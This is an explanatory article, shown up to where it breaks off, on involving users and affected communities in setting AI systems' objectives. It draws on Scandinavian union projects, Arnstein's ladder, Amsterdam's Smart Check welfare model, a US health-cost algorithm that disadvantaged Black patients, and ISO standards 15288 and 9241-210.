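# Setting the objectives of AI systems together with their users and the communities they affect

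## What participation in design means and where it comes from

Participation in design means involving the people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, in decisions about what it should do and how it should work. Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed the practice in the 1970s, as employers brought computers onto the shop floor, and designers have since used it in hospitals, libraries and city planning. For artificial intelligence (AI), the first such decision is what a system is for. The people who commission and build AI systems commonly make that decision among themselves and seek other views afterwards.

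Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019. Smart Check was a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, and it was meant to pick out welfare applications for fraud investigators to examine. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), city employees first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The developers dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's criticism. In March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the project, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city still tested the model on live applications in 2023. That November the alderman for social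 affairs stopped it because his staff could not show that it did not discriminate.

There are conflicting accounts of the pilot. The reporters, who obtained the model and its data, found that it flagged more people than the city had intended and picked cases no better than caseworkers did. The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports better performance than the old method, fewer false alarms and an inconclusive test for bias. Council members doubted that the city should score applicants at all, however well the model performed, but the city had spent two years on the system before anyone asked them. Earlier talks might not have won them over, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have backed it, but a refusal in 2019 would have cost the city far less than one in 2022.

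A system's *objective* is what its makers want it to achieve. It includes the system's stated purpose, the quantity it predicts or optimises, and the measure of its success. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city stated that Smart Check's purpose was to keep residents from receiving benefits unlawfully and falling into debt, and to spare entitled applicants a needless investigation. The model predicted only whether an application resembled those in which investigators had found problems, based on 3,400 earlier investigations. The outcomes of those investigations served as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what people care about. Success meant flagging fewer applicants, finding errors in a larger share of those flagged, and wrongly flagging people of different backgrounds at similar rates. The city could have chosen a different purpose, prediction or measure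 of success. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had never applied.

A *stakeholder* is any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. Two kinds matter most here. An *intended user* operates the system or works with its output, as Amsterdam's caseworkers would have done. An *affected non-user* does not use the system, but it changes their life, as with the applicants whom Smart Check scored. *Decision power* is the ability to decide questions about the system, including whether to build it. *Consultation* means asking people for their views while others keep that power. Amsterdam consulted representatives of its affected non-users but kept the decision power.

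### Three union projects

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF) resolved in 1970 to start its own research on the computer systems that managers were introducing in its members' factories. The project, pioneered by the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, ran from January 1971 to the summer of 1973. Under its first, conventional plan, two researchers and two union officials would study a few planning systems, survey the union's goals and derive demands from them, while local unions at four workplaces served as reference groups. Pelle Ehn explains in *Scandinavian Design*, a first-hand account of the Scandinavian work, that this failed because the union had no settled goals to survey, whereas managers had discussed for decades what they wanted from such systems.

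The researchers then reversed the roles, and local unions picked problems from their own workplaces and formed investigation groups. The groups met for two to three hours at least twice a week, with help from the researchers. One group assessed a production information system that the company was still developing, and another drafted proposals for reorganising a main assembly line. *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) reports that at one of the factories, a new planning system would inevitably have led to more overtime, and that its shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look any up. Both problems followed from what management wanted the system for, not from programming errors.

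A set of agreements gave force to the groups' work. A local union signed the first "data agreement" with an employer at the beginning of 1974, and the national federations of unions and employers signed a central one in April 1975. Management now had to inform employees' representatives early enough for them to respond before a decision took effect, and in language that nonspecialists could follow. The representatives gained access to all documentation on the hardware and software concerned. Workplaces began to elect data shop stewards, who were union representatives for computer questions. The University of Oslo's course slides *Participatory Design* (2022) trace the participation rules in section 4-2 of Norway's Working Environment Act to these agreements.

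In Sweden, the DEMOS project (1975–79) took the approach to a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a State Railways repair shop in Örebro. The railway's management had announced in 1974 that a computer system called ISA-KLAR would plan the shop's repair work. ISA-KLAR broke each job into steps as small as crawling into position or removing a cotter pin, and gave each step a standard time. Management put at least one union representative in every project group, but after two years the union was dissatisfied with its influence and with what it had learned about the system. It asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings.

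In the discussions that followed, the union and the researchers agreed that the timings mattered less than the prospect of ISA-KLAR taking the skill out of the work. A union group of 14 people took up the larger question of how the shop should plan repairs. Ehn writes that this question was never on the agenda of management's own groups, where consultants kept developing the system "under the cover of technical discussions". The local union, backed by the national union, demanded a halt until both sides had agreed on how to govern the system's design and use, and management officially accepted. Small planning groups, in which repair workers did the design, then proposed that everyone learn the full repair cycle and that teams plan their own work. The workers claimed this proved that the shop could run well without ISA-KLAR.

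In May 1978 the Örebro union demanded the right to negotiate a project's directives before the project started, to approve the design methods, and to have the means for its own parallel investigation, with the cost counted as part of the investment. These demands came closer to a share in setting objectives than anything in the Norwegian agreements, which secured information and a hearing. Swedish law gave unions less than this. Under the Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, an employer had to negotiate with the local union before making "major changes" in production, but if the talks failed the employer decided. The act also left room for dispute over what counted as a major change and whether employers had to disclose early plans. Prime Minister Olof Palme called it the greatest reform since universal suffrage, and many union members who had expected a reform on that scale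 were disappointed.

DEMOS and its sister projects also faced a problem that agreements could not solve. A union could reject a system, but the alternatives on the market reflected much the same priorities. So UTOPIA, which began in 1981, aimed to design new technology. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005) describes its laboratory at the Swedish Centre for Working Life, an institute funded by a wage tax on employers. About 15 people took part in the project, which developed software for laying out newspaper pages. Nordic unions representing some 120,000 printers, typographers and other graphic workers supported it. The designers began with formal system descriptions, which the graphic workers found too abstract to discuss. Mock-ups worked far better because the workers could lay out a page and show what they needed by doing the job, using paper boxes for the mouse and laser printer and large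 drawings for the screens.

The project published requirement specifications in 1983, and unions used them in bargaining. Liber, a state-owned publisher and computer supplier, built a pilot system and tried it at several newspapers, but ran short of capital and sold the rights before it had a finished product. In *User Participation*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994) criticize UTOPIA for working on behalf of one craft, the graphic workers. They found little in its proposed work agreements for the perforator typists, women who typed up journalists' copy and whose jobs the same technology put in question. The graphic workers had about as full a part in the design as anyone in this history, but their participation did not give everyone affected a voice.

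### How the techniques outlived the bargaining

Software designers around the world adopted the mock-ups, prototypes and workshops from UTOPIA, but not the agreements and the independent investigations. Bødker and Kyng attribute this partly to the decline of the unions and partly to UTOPIA's failure to bring a viable product to market, which left workplaces choosing among the same mainstream systems as before. Unions came to treat computers as they treated wages and hours, with little attention to real alternatives.

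Bjerknes and Bratteteig observed in 1994 that computers had moved into leisure and all kinds of work, and that attention was shifting from workers to customers. A metalworker could bargain with an employer through a union, but someone buying a consumer program can only decline to buy it. A company that invites customers to a workshop does so for its own reasons and may ignore what they say. They add that from the mid-1980s, the pursuit of democracy was left to the conscience of individual developers, with no professional organisation to support them when conflict came. Few organisations found a way to influence the consumer market. Bødker and Kyng record one that did, the Swedish union confederation TCO, which certified computer screens. Its label became so common that buyers forgot a union had created it.

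The term "participatory design" came to be used more loosely as the practice itself loosened. Wacnik, Daly and Verma (2024), in *Participatory Design*, reviewed 88 design articles and found that the term covered almost any project that engaged stakeholders in some way. Most of the articles (65) described people taking part at several stages, but in some, managers or teachers had directed the participants to attend. That is very different from a union choosing its own subject. Bødker and Kyng conclude that current participatory design refines its techniques but does not extend to defining design goals or choosing what to build.

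### Who decides, and about what

Since the labels have blurred, it helps to ask of each tradition who makes the decisions and which decisions are open.

In *user-centred design*, the most common process in industry, designers study users to learn their needs and later test designs with them. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is the designers who turn what users tell them into design decisions. Users can influence how well the product fits their tasks, but whoever commissions it has usually already set its purpose. Human-centred design, set out in the standard ISO 9241-210, likewise builds systems around users' needs, tasks and feedback.

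*Participatory design* gives the people who will live with a technology a direct say in decisions about it. Those decisions include how work is organised around the tool, as they did in Örebro. In *Participatory AI*, Stimson and Raper (2024) contrast designing with users and designing for them, and hold that participants should also choose when and how far they are involved. They define end users as the people the product would affect. That definition fits a typesetter well enough, but with AI it does not distinguish an Amsterdam caseworker from an Amsterdam applicant, so a project that recruits only caseworkers could pass for participatory.

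In *co-design*, designers and stakeholders create together throughout the design process. It usually lacks participatory design's explicit aim of shifting power, and it tends to focus on a particular product. Participants may invent much of that product without having any say in whether the organisation should make it.

In *value-sensitive design*, designers start from people's moral values and deliberately consider those who never use the system. The designers identify the values and build them in, so they normally keep the power to decide. Stimson and Raper illustrate a difficulty with this method using the example of a care home robot. Residents may hold opposing values, and the method does not settle which should guide the design. Even an undisputed value, such as honesty, does not by itself translate into a technical requirement.

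### Arnstein's ladder

The question of who decides has a longer history in public planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) drew on United States programmes for urban renewal and poverty relief, and on Model Cities, a programme for run-down neighbourhoods. Officials in all of them claimed to involve residents. Arnstein defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked eight practices by how much power they gave to people who had little.

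| Rung | Group | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Manage the programme themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold a majority of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate and trade concessions with officials |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, often from a few seats on a board, while officials decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions in surveys, meetings and hearings |
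| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Receive information, with little chance to answer |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Attend activities that aim to correct their own attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to plans that officials have already made |

By these definitions, Amsterdam's Participation Council stood on the fifth rung. It had a standing seat, technical briefings and some effect on the model, but the city reserved the right to judge its advice.

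Two of Arnstein's examples concern how objectives are set. Many surveys reported that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their neighbourhoods. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could ask for, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. Even an accurate count of preferences can therefore mislead if the people who write the questions have already narrowed the options. In the second example, planners in Denver had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners and residents agreed to create credit institutions instead of the education programme. This changed the project's aim, even though it was only consultation,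 the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder.

Arnstein knew that the ladder was a simplification. Neither officials nor poor residents form a single bloc, and a real scale might have 150 rungs with blurred edges. The same practice can also belong on different rungs, because an agency may hire local people for their knowledge or to keep them quiet. The ladder leaves out obstacles on both sides, including officials' racism and paternalism and the difficulty a distrustful community has in organising a group that represents it. The Denver case suggests a further limit, which is that the ladder measures how much power people hold but shows little about which questions they get to discuss.

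### Four questions and four modes

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, from participatory design to the theory of democratic deliberation, and draws from them a framework of four questions that anyone running or judging an AI project can ask about it.

Some organisers involve people in design because they expect better results, though "better" may mean a system that reflects people's needs or one that brings its makers profit and legitimacy. Others hold that people have a right to take part in what affects them. An organiser can have both motives, but one who wants only results has no reason to keep involving people when a project is already likely to succeed without their help.

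Participatory projects differ in what participants can influence. At one end, participants rank options that experts have drawn up in advance, and they cannot express a preference outside the list. At the other, they help define the problem, or even the research project itself.

Project leaders may handpick participants, draw a random sample to represent the population, or seek out marginalised people whom the design will affect. Each method produces a different group with a different idea of what the system should do.

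Participation can take several forms. A poll records the opinions people already hold. A deliberative meeting gives them evidence and time to change their minds, and a workshop with prototypes lets them show knowledge they might struggle to put into words.

For each of these questions, the framework distinguishes four modes of participation, which differ in how much say participants have. Amsterdam could have *consulted* welfare applicants by asking them to rank several definitions of fairness. It could have *included* them by having them debate policy options that officials had drafted. In the *collaborate* mode, applicants and data scientists would have drawn up candidate systems together for the city to choose from. Applicants would have *owned* the project if they had shaped the procedure as well as the outcome, and so could have concluded that the city needed no algorithm. A project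 can use different modes for different questions. When Delgado and colleagues applied the framework to 80 research papers, they found mostly consultation.

Unlike Arnstein's ladder, the modes do not imply that higher is better. Delgado and colleagues write that giving stakeholders ownership is not necessarily the right goal for every project, and they advise against judging a project by its mode alone. This advice is reasonable. An elected city government, for example, answers to all its residents and may have reason to keep the final decision on how it checks welfare claims. It can still ask applicants whether it should build an AI system for this before it starts, and tell them in advance how it will use their answers.

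## What is decided when the objective is set, and why timing matters

Before Amsterdam's Participation Council saw the plan for Smart Check, the city had already made several decisions, including the decision to score welfare applicants. A project that uses AI to make predictions about people involves at least six decisions: what the system is for, whether to use AI at all, what quantity the model will predict or optimise, which data will represent that quantity, how to measure success, and at what score someone will act. Each decision limits the ones after it, so people who join late can influence only the decisions that remain.

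Data scientists call part of this work *problem formulation*, which means turning a practical aim into a task that a model can perform. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on where unfairness enters machine-learning projects, gives the example of a bank choosing whom to lend to. The bank wants creditworthy customers, and its data scientists turn this into predicting the probability that someone will miss a payment. A customer who once missed a payment because an employer paid late could explain why that probability is not the same as creditworthiness.

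### From purpose to threshold

The same data can serve different purposes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how US universities use "financial-aid leveraging" to find the smallest discount that will attract each student they want. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a needy student's full tuition at some schools, and split it into four discounts for wealthier applicants who will pay the rest. Over four years this brings in an extra $240,000. The university could instead have looked for the most diverse class that would reach a certain graduation rate. Its analysts can see who enrolled and what they paid. People who never applied because of the price know why they stayed away, but they don't appear in the analysts' data.

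The next decision is whether the purpose calls for AI. People who do the work often know whether a lack of predictions is what holds it back. In Örebro, the repair workers maintained that teams could plan their own jobs without ISA-KLAR. A welfare caseworker might know that most mistakes on application forms come from one confusing question, which the city could rewrite. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, warn that a more accurate model for predicting crime would not address many objections to policing, and that it can hide problems such as officers not living in the neighbourhoods they police. Residents of those neighbourhoods can say whether they need better predictions or different policing.

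If a predictive model is to be used, someone must choose what it predicts. An employer who wants "good" sales staff may measure this by sales figures because they are easy to monitor. Sales staff know what the figures leave out, such as who had the richest territory and who closed deals by promising what colleagues could not deliver. The choice also affects who gets hired. Passi and Barocas point out that an employer may pick a target that disadvantages one group when another target would have served the business just as well.

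Developers then choose the data. Police forces have used arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests also depend on where officers patrol and whom they stop. A model trained on arrests learns these policing patterns. Its developers will probably test it on arrest records too, so the tests will not reveal the error. Residents know of offences that led to no arrest, and of arrests that should never have been made. Amsterdam's records had a similar gap, since they held no findings about applicants whom nobody had investigated.

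Developers commonly measure success by how often a model is right, but the people who use its output or are affected by it care about particular errors. A caseworker knows how many hours a false alarm takes up, and an applicant knows what it is like to live without income during an investigation. People who know the system's original purpose can also check whether anyone is measuring it. Part of Smart Check's stated purpose was to keep residents out of debt, but none of the city's three measures of success concerned debt.

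The last decision is the threshold, the score at which someone acts. A lower threshold catches more of the cases the system is meant to detect but also raises more false alarms. A simple formula can find the best threshold, but only after people have judged how bad each kind of error is. Those who would suffer the errors have good reason to take part in that judgement.

### How a goal became a credit score

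In practice a team may make these decisions several times and out of order. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes a case that one of its authors saw while working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company from June to November 2017. It took place at a subsidiary that the paper calls CarCorp, which collected the details of people who needed a car loan but had poor or short credit histories, and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

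The team agreed that a good lead was a person whom a dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the team had too little data to predict dealers' decisions. Market research suggested that people with credit scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The team therefore dropped the matching and tried to predict whether each person's score was above 500.

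CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Many of these leads were in the 476 to 525 range, which included the cut-off, and the models did little better than chance in that range. The team tried free tax data, decided against buying better data that it could not test first, and halted the project two months later.

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for whether the person could get finance, which stood for the quality of the lead. Each substitution made sense given the data, but together they changed who stood to gain. Under the matching plan, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, though the model would have copied any bias in the dealers' past choices. The cut-off would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, including people like those dealers had financed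 before, but it might have led dealers to consider people they had overlooked. It is not obvious which plan is fairer, and nobody on the project explicitly debated it; the available data and the price of more data determined the choice.

The borrowers had no part in this. CarCorp's business analyst complained that there were thousands of reasons for bad credit, such as a divorce or a period of unstable income, and that the company couldn't tell which applied. The borrowers knew, but a single meeting with them at the start would have dealt with "lead quality" and missed the later switch to credit scores. Early involvement is therefore enough only if the team also agrees to go back to people whenever the target changes. Without that agreement, the team is unlikely to do so. Passi and Barocas quote a white paper by Barocas and other researchers, which warns that teams make many of these decisions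 quickly, before they know whether the project will work, and rarely reconsider them.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

CarCorp's model was never used, but a US health algorithm with a similar flaw affected millions of patients. Health systems ran programmes that gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so they used commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, its predictions and records of what later happened to the patients.

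The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most. Since that is hard to predict, health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The manufacturer then used the next year's medical spending as a proxy for need. The model predicted each patient's spending from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for enrolment. For other patients above the 55th percentile, their own doctors considered whether the programme would help.

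Spending seemed a reasonable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, and insurers' records of spending were complete and easy to obtain. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients who attended the hospital between 2013 and 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. A developer who checked the model against its own target would have found almost no bias. But at any given score, the Black patients were sicker, with worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

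This happened because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including difficulties with transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. The model predicted spending accurately, but spending was low for some people because they had not received care they needed.

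To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to close this gap completely, so for a more realistic test they trained three new models in the same way and changed only the target.

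| What the model predicted | Black patients among the top-scoring 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the choice between the models depended on the programme's purpose. Standard checks might not have led anyone to reconsider the cost target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes a test of whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes, which cost would probably have passed because sicker patients generally cost more. The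 problem appears only when someone compares groups of patients, and they must first suspect that the groups receive different care.

Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%. These doctors were the system's intended users and had the patients' records, but they became involved after others had chosen the target.

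After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. By October 2019 they were working together on an improved version for a later release, and the researchers were unpaid. Kusner and Loftus opened their 2020 article with the case and recommended that developers build predictive algorithms together with the people the algorithms are likely to affect. The study is also used in university teaching. For example, Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints it.

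The case is strong evidence that the choice of target matters, but weaker evidence for participation. Researchers found the flaw by analysing records, and specialists had known for at least two decades that less money went to Black patients than to others with the same needs. One well-read expert on the project might have caught the flaw. Still, with only a plain explanation of the target, patients who had missed care because they had no transport, and the nurses who treated them later, could have questioned it before anyone trained a model.

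### Better systems, or a right to a say

One of the two main arguments for involving people early is that it leads to better systems. Users know their tasks and their workplace, and *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) notes that much of this knowledge is tacit and hard to draw out by the usual methods. This is a factual claim and could turn out to be wrong.

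The other argument is that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not the system improves as a result. The Scandinavian unions based this on democracy at work. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026), a framework by an independent researcher, bases it on *epistemic injustice*. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses this term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. One form is *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice. Another is *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people cannot make others understand an experience because no shared concept for it exists. Women who faced sexual harassment at work in the 1960s, for instance, had no term for it.

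Developers setting an objective commit testimonial injustice if they dismiss a patient's account of going without care as an anecdote because of who the patient is. Insurance claims don't record treatment that never took place, so a team that works only from claims has no way to express what that patient went through.

The argument from rights is strongest for people who cannot opt out. A customer who dislikes a shopping recommendation can ignore it, but a welfare applicant cannot take their claim to another city hall, and many patients never knew that an algorithm had scored them. The argument does not settle how much say anyone should have, because a right to be heard is weaker than a right to decide, and people with equal rights may want opposite things.

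### Does involving users improve results?

Researchers have studied for decades whether involving users produces better systems, mostly in ordinary business software. In an early review, *User Involvement and MIS Success*, Ives and Olson (1984) judged that much of the research on management information systems was methodologically flawed and that the benefits were unproven. Only 36% of the 22 studies they covered found a positive effect.

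Later reviews are more favourable, though the effects they report are modest. *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999) combined 25 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between participation and four of six measures of success. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined 82 studies and called participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation benefited users' attitudes and behaviour more than productivity.

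*Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) covers 50 studies that compared how a development project was run, including how much users took part, with the success of the system. Although 47 of them reported only positive links, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even the highest correlation accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in success.

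Bano and Zowghi reviewed 87 studies from 1980 to 2012 on whether user participation helps projects succeed. In their main text, they report that 59 had positive results, 7 negative and 21 inconclusive, but in their abstract the figures are 52, 12 and 23. More than half of the studies were surveys. Two-thirds of the surveys found a positive effect, compared with about 40% of the case studies, in which researchers look at projects more closely. Only 11 of the 87 studies were experiments. Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether participation made a project succeed or whether well-run organisations are more likely to involve users.

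Another weakness is that most of the research measures success by user satisfaction, and people who helped design a system may like it better for that reason alone. Other studies measured how much people used a system, the quality of the software or its data, or whether the project kept to its schedule and budget. None of these measures would have revealed the fault in the health algorithm, because the people it harmed were not its users.

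There is even less evidence about timing. Bano and Zowghi report that many researchers recommend involving users early, but they found no studies that compared project phases well enough to show when involvement works best. In *Efficacy of functional user impact on information system development*, He and Sheu (2014) found in a study of 35 projects that clear user expectations early on significantly improved the chance of success, while expectations that emerged late made no obvious difference. Involvement in itself did not help. These findings fit the case for starting early, but they come from one small study. They also suggest that involvement helps only if users and developers come out of it knowing what the system should do.

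Anyone planning such a process can therefore expect more satisfied users and hope for a somewhat better system, but the research does not justify promising more. It offers almost no guidance on affected people who don't use the system, so the main reasons to include them are the argument from rights and cases such as the health algorithm.

### Objections to starting early

Some critics doubt that people can usefully discuss a system they have never seen, especially one as hard to explain as AI. Bratteteig and Verne raised this doubt in an article asking whether AI makes participatory design obsolete, arguing that even designers cannot foresee the effects of what they build, because these depend on statistics and training data. Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, reply that this is true of neural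 networks but not of simpler methods, such as classifying a case by its closest matches among past cases. Their reply is weaker now that the best-known AI systems are neural networks. A better reply is that people can discuss an objective without knowing how the model works. For example, a patient can dispute that spending measures illness without knowing how the software predicts spending. The objection does hold for people who have not been told what else is possible, like the mothers in Arnstein's example who asked for playgrounds. Organisers have to present them with real alternatives, including having no system.

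A related objection is that people discover what they need only when they try something out, as UTOPIA's graphic workers did with their mock-ups. Bratteteig and Verne add that a system which keeps learning can be judged only over time, so an early verdict on its design means little. They propose that designers and participants discuss possible futures and steer away from the bad ones. These are good reasons to return to people with prototypes, but not to wait for a prototype before involving them. A working prototype already has a purpose and a target, and people who first meet the project at that point will probably be asked how to improve it, not whether it should exist. A team can also mock up an objective, for example by ranking 20 invented patients once by expected cost and once by illness, then asking nurses which list they would rather work from.

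Early talks can also raise expectations that the project later fails to meet. Abelein and Paech cite a 1982 study in which participation was associated with less success in resolving conflicts, and suggest that taking part had raised users' expectations. The evidence is thin and mixed. Of the 87 studies in Bano and Zowghi's review, two reported that involvement made users' expectations unrealistic and two that it made them more realistic. Organisers can reduce the risk by saying at the start which decisions are open and who will make them. If managers have already decided to build the system, it is better to say so than to hold a discussion about whether to build it.

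The most practical objection to involving users and communities is that it takes time and money. A 1996 study in Abelein and Paech's review found four negative correlations between user participation and keeping a project on time and within budget. Delay can also hurt the people a system is meant to help, such as a patient who needs a nurse now and can't wait a year for a fairer algorithm. However, two studies in Bano and Zowghi's review reported that involvement lowered costs because the system needed fewer changes after launch. How much involvement is justified depends on what is at stake. An afternoon with the staff may be enough for a tool that sorts a company's own documents, whereas a system that helps decide who receives medical care or welfare justifies months of work. In either case, the cheapest time to discuss the purpose, and whether to use AI at all, is before the team has collected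 any data, when changing course means little more than rewriting a proposal.

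## What ISO standards and EU law ask for

A team that wants to involve people before it settles an objective can cite international standards in support. Research on participation in AI usually cites ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which covers the development of any engineered system from first idea to retirement, and ISO 9241-210, which covers the design of interactive systems around the people who use them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It wrote 15288 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. Both standards can apply to AI systems, although they were written for a much wider range of products, including vending machines.

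ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An organisation that claims to follow one has to meet its requirements, which ISO marks with the word "shall". "Should" marks a recommendation and "can" marks a possibility. Introductions, notes and annexes labelled "informative" explain a standard but normally impose no requirements. The verb in a sentence about affected people therefore usually shows whether the sentence is a requirement, a recommendation or only a possibility.

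### ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288: purpose first, then needs

The current edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (2023) divides the work on a system into 30 processes. The first technical process is business or mission analysis, in which an organisation defines a problem or opportunity and what would count as success. The second is stakeholder needs and requirements definition, in which the project team works out what users and others need. The team then defines the requirements for the system itself, followed by its architecture and design. An organisation may repeat processes or run several at once, so the order is not rigid, but the introduction stresses defining stakeholders' needs, concerns, priorities and constraints early in development.

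*Business or Mission Analysis*, written by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan for the online guide Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, explains the first process. A "project champion" finds the people in the organisation who are affected by a problem or would gain from an opportunity. The champion asks how it affects them, writes a statement of the problem and gets their agreement to it. These people then explain how they would recognise success, and the champion turns their answers into a mission, goals, objectives and numerical measures. The possible solutions include a new system, a change to an old one or a different way of working. Finally, the organisation decides whether to go ahead, mainly by checking that the project fits its strategy.

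This process therefore covers at least three of the decisions that make up an AI system's objective: what it is for, whether to build it, and how to measure its success. Most participants are insiders. Katz and colleagues note that stakeholders at this stage often include senior members of the organisation, and that more stakeholders join in the next process.

Their example is a company that plans to sell a machine that makes several hot drinks. The company's mission is to increase revenue. Consumers want a drink within two minutes, and the company wants to raise its market share by 20%. Where the aims of users and the business conflict, for example over price and profit, the company ranks them by its own strategy. This does little harm with a drinks machine, because a dissatisfied customer can buy a different one. If a welfare office used the same rule, it would decide how much applicants'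 interests counted against its own, and the applicants could not go elsewhere.

The second process involves more people. Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, in *Stakeholder Needs Definition*, write that a project must identify all relevant stakeholders and include them from the beginning, and they list the public among those with an interest at the concept stage. The team interviews people or holds workshops to ask what they need, how important it is and why. Asking why matters because people often name a solution instead of the need behind it. For instance, a caseworker who asks for a risk score may really need fewer incomplete application forms. The team records each need and its source, and checks with the stakeholders that it has represented their needs properly.

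By then the team already has a problem statement, goals and measures from the first process. It should ask stakeholders what they think of these, and Katz and colleagues expect the team to move back and forth between the two processes, so an applicant's objection could still lead it to reconsider the purpose. But only "approving authorities", the stakeholders responsible for formally certifying or accepting the system, can approve it, and being a source of needs does not make someone an approving authority. An organiser who wants affected people to influence the purpose would do better to invite them into the first process, while the problem statement is still a draft.

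The definition of a stakeholder in 15288 is broad enough to include affected communities. Its examples include people whom a system influences "positively or negatively", and a note adds that some stakeholders may oppose the system. The members of Amsterdam's Participation Council who wanted no scoring at all would therefore count. Yet ISO/IEC/IEEE describe involving stakeholders as a means, "with the ultimate goal of achieving customer satisfaction". A customer is the person or organisation that receives a product or service, and may be a department of the organisation that provides it. For Smart Check, the obvious customer was the department that wanted to find incorrect applications. The system could fully satisfy that department even if the people it scored objected to it.

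A claim to follow 15288 can also mean different things. An organisation can claim full conformance, either to the outcomes of processes or to their tasks, or it can adapt the processes and claim "tailored" conformance. It may select only the processes that suit its purpose. The standard does not prescribe a method, or the format and content of the records. Someone assessing a supplier will learn more by asking whether the claim covers business or mission analysis, who took part in it, and what changed as a result than by reading the certificate or contract clause that mentions the standard.

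### ISO 9241-210: users take part, others are taken into account

ISO (2019) wrote 9241-210 for people who manage the design of interactive systems. The 2019 edition is still current, since ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. It recommends that any human-centred project follow six principles:

1. The design rests on an explicit understanding of users, their tasks and their surroundings.
2. Users take part throughout design and development.
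3. Evaluation from the users' point of view drives and refines the design.
4. The team works iteratively, revising its descriptions and prototypes as it learns more.
5. The design addresses the whole user experience, including people's feelings and expectations as well as ease of use.
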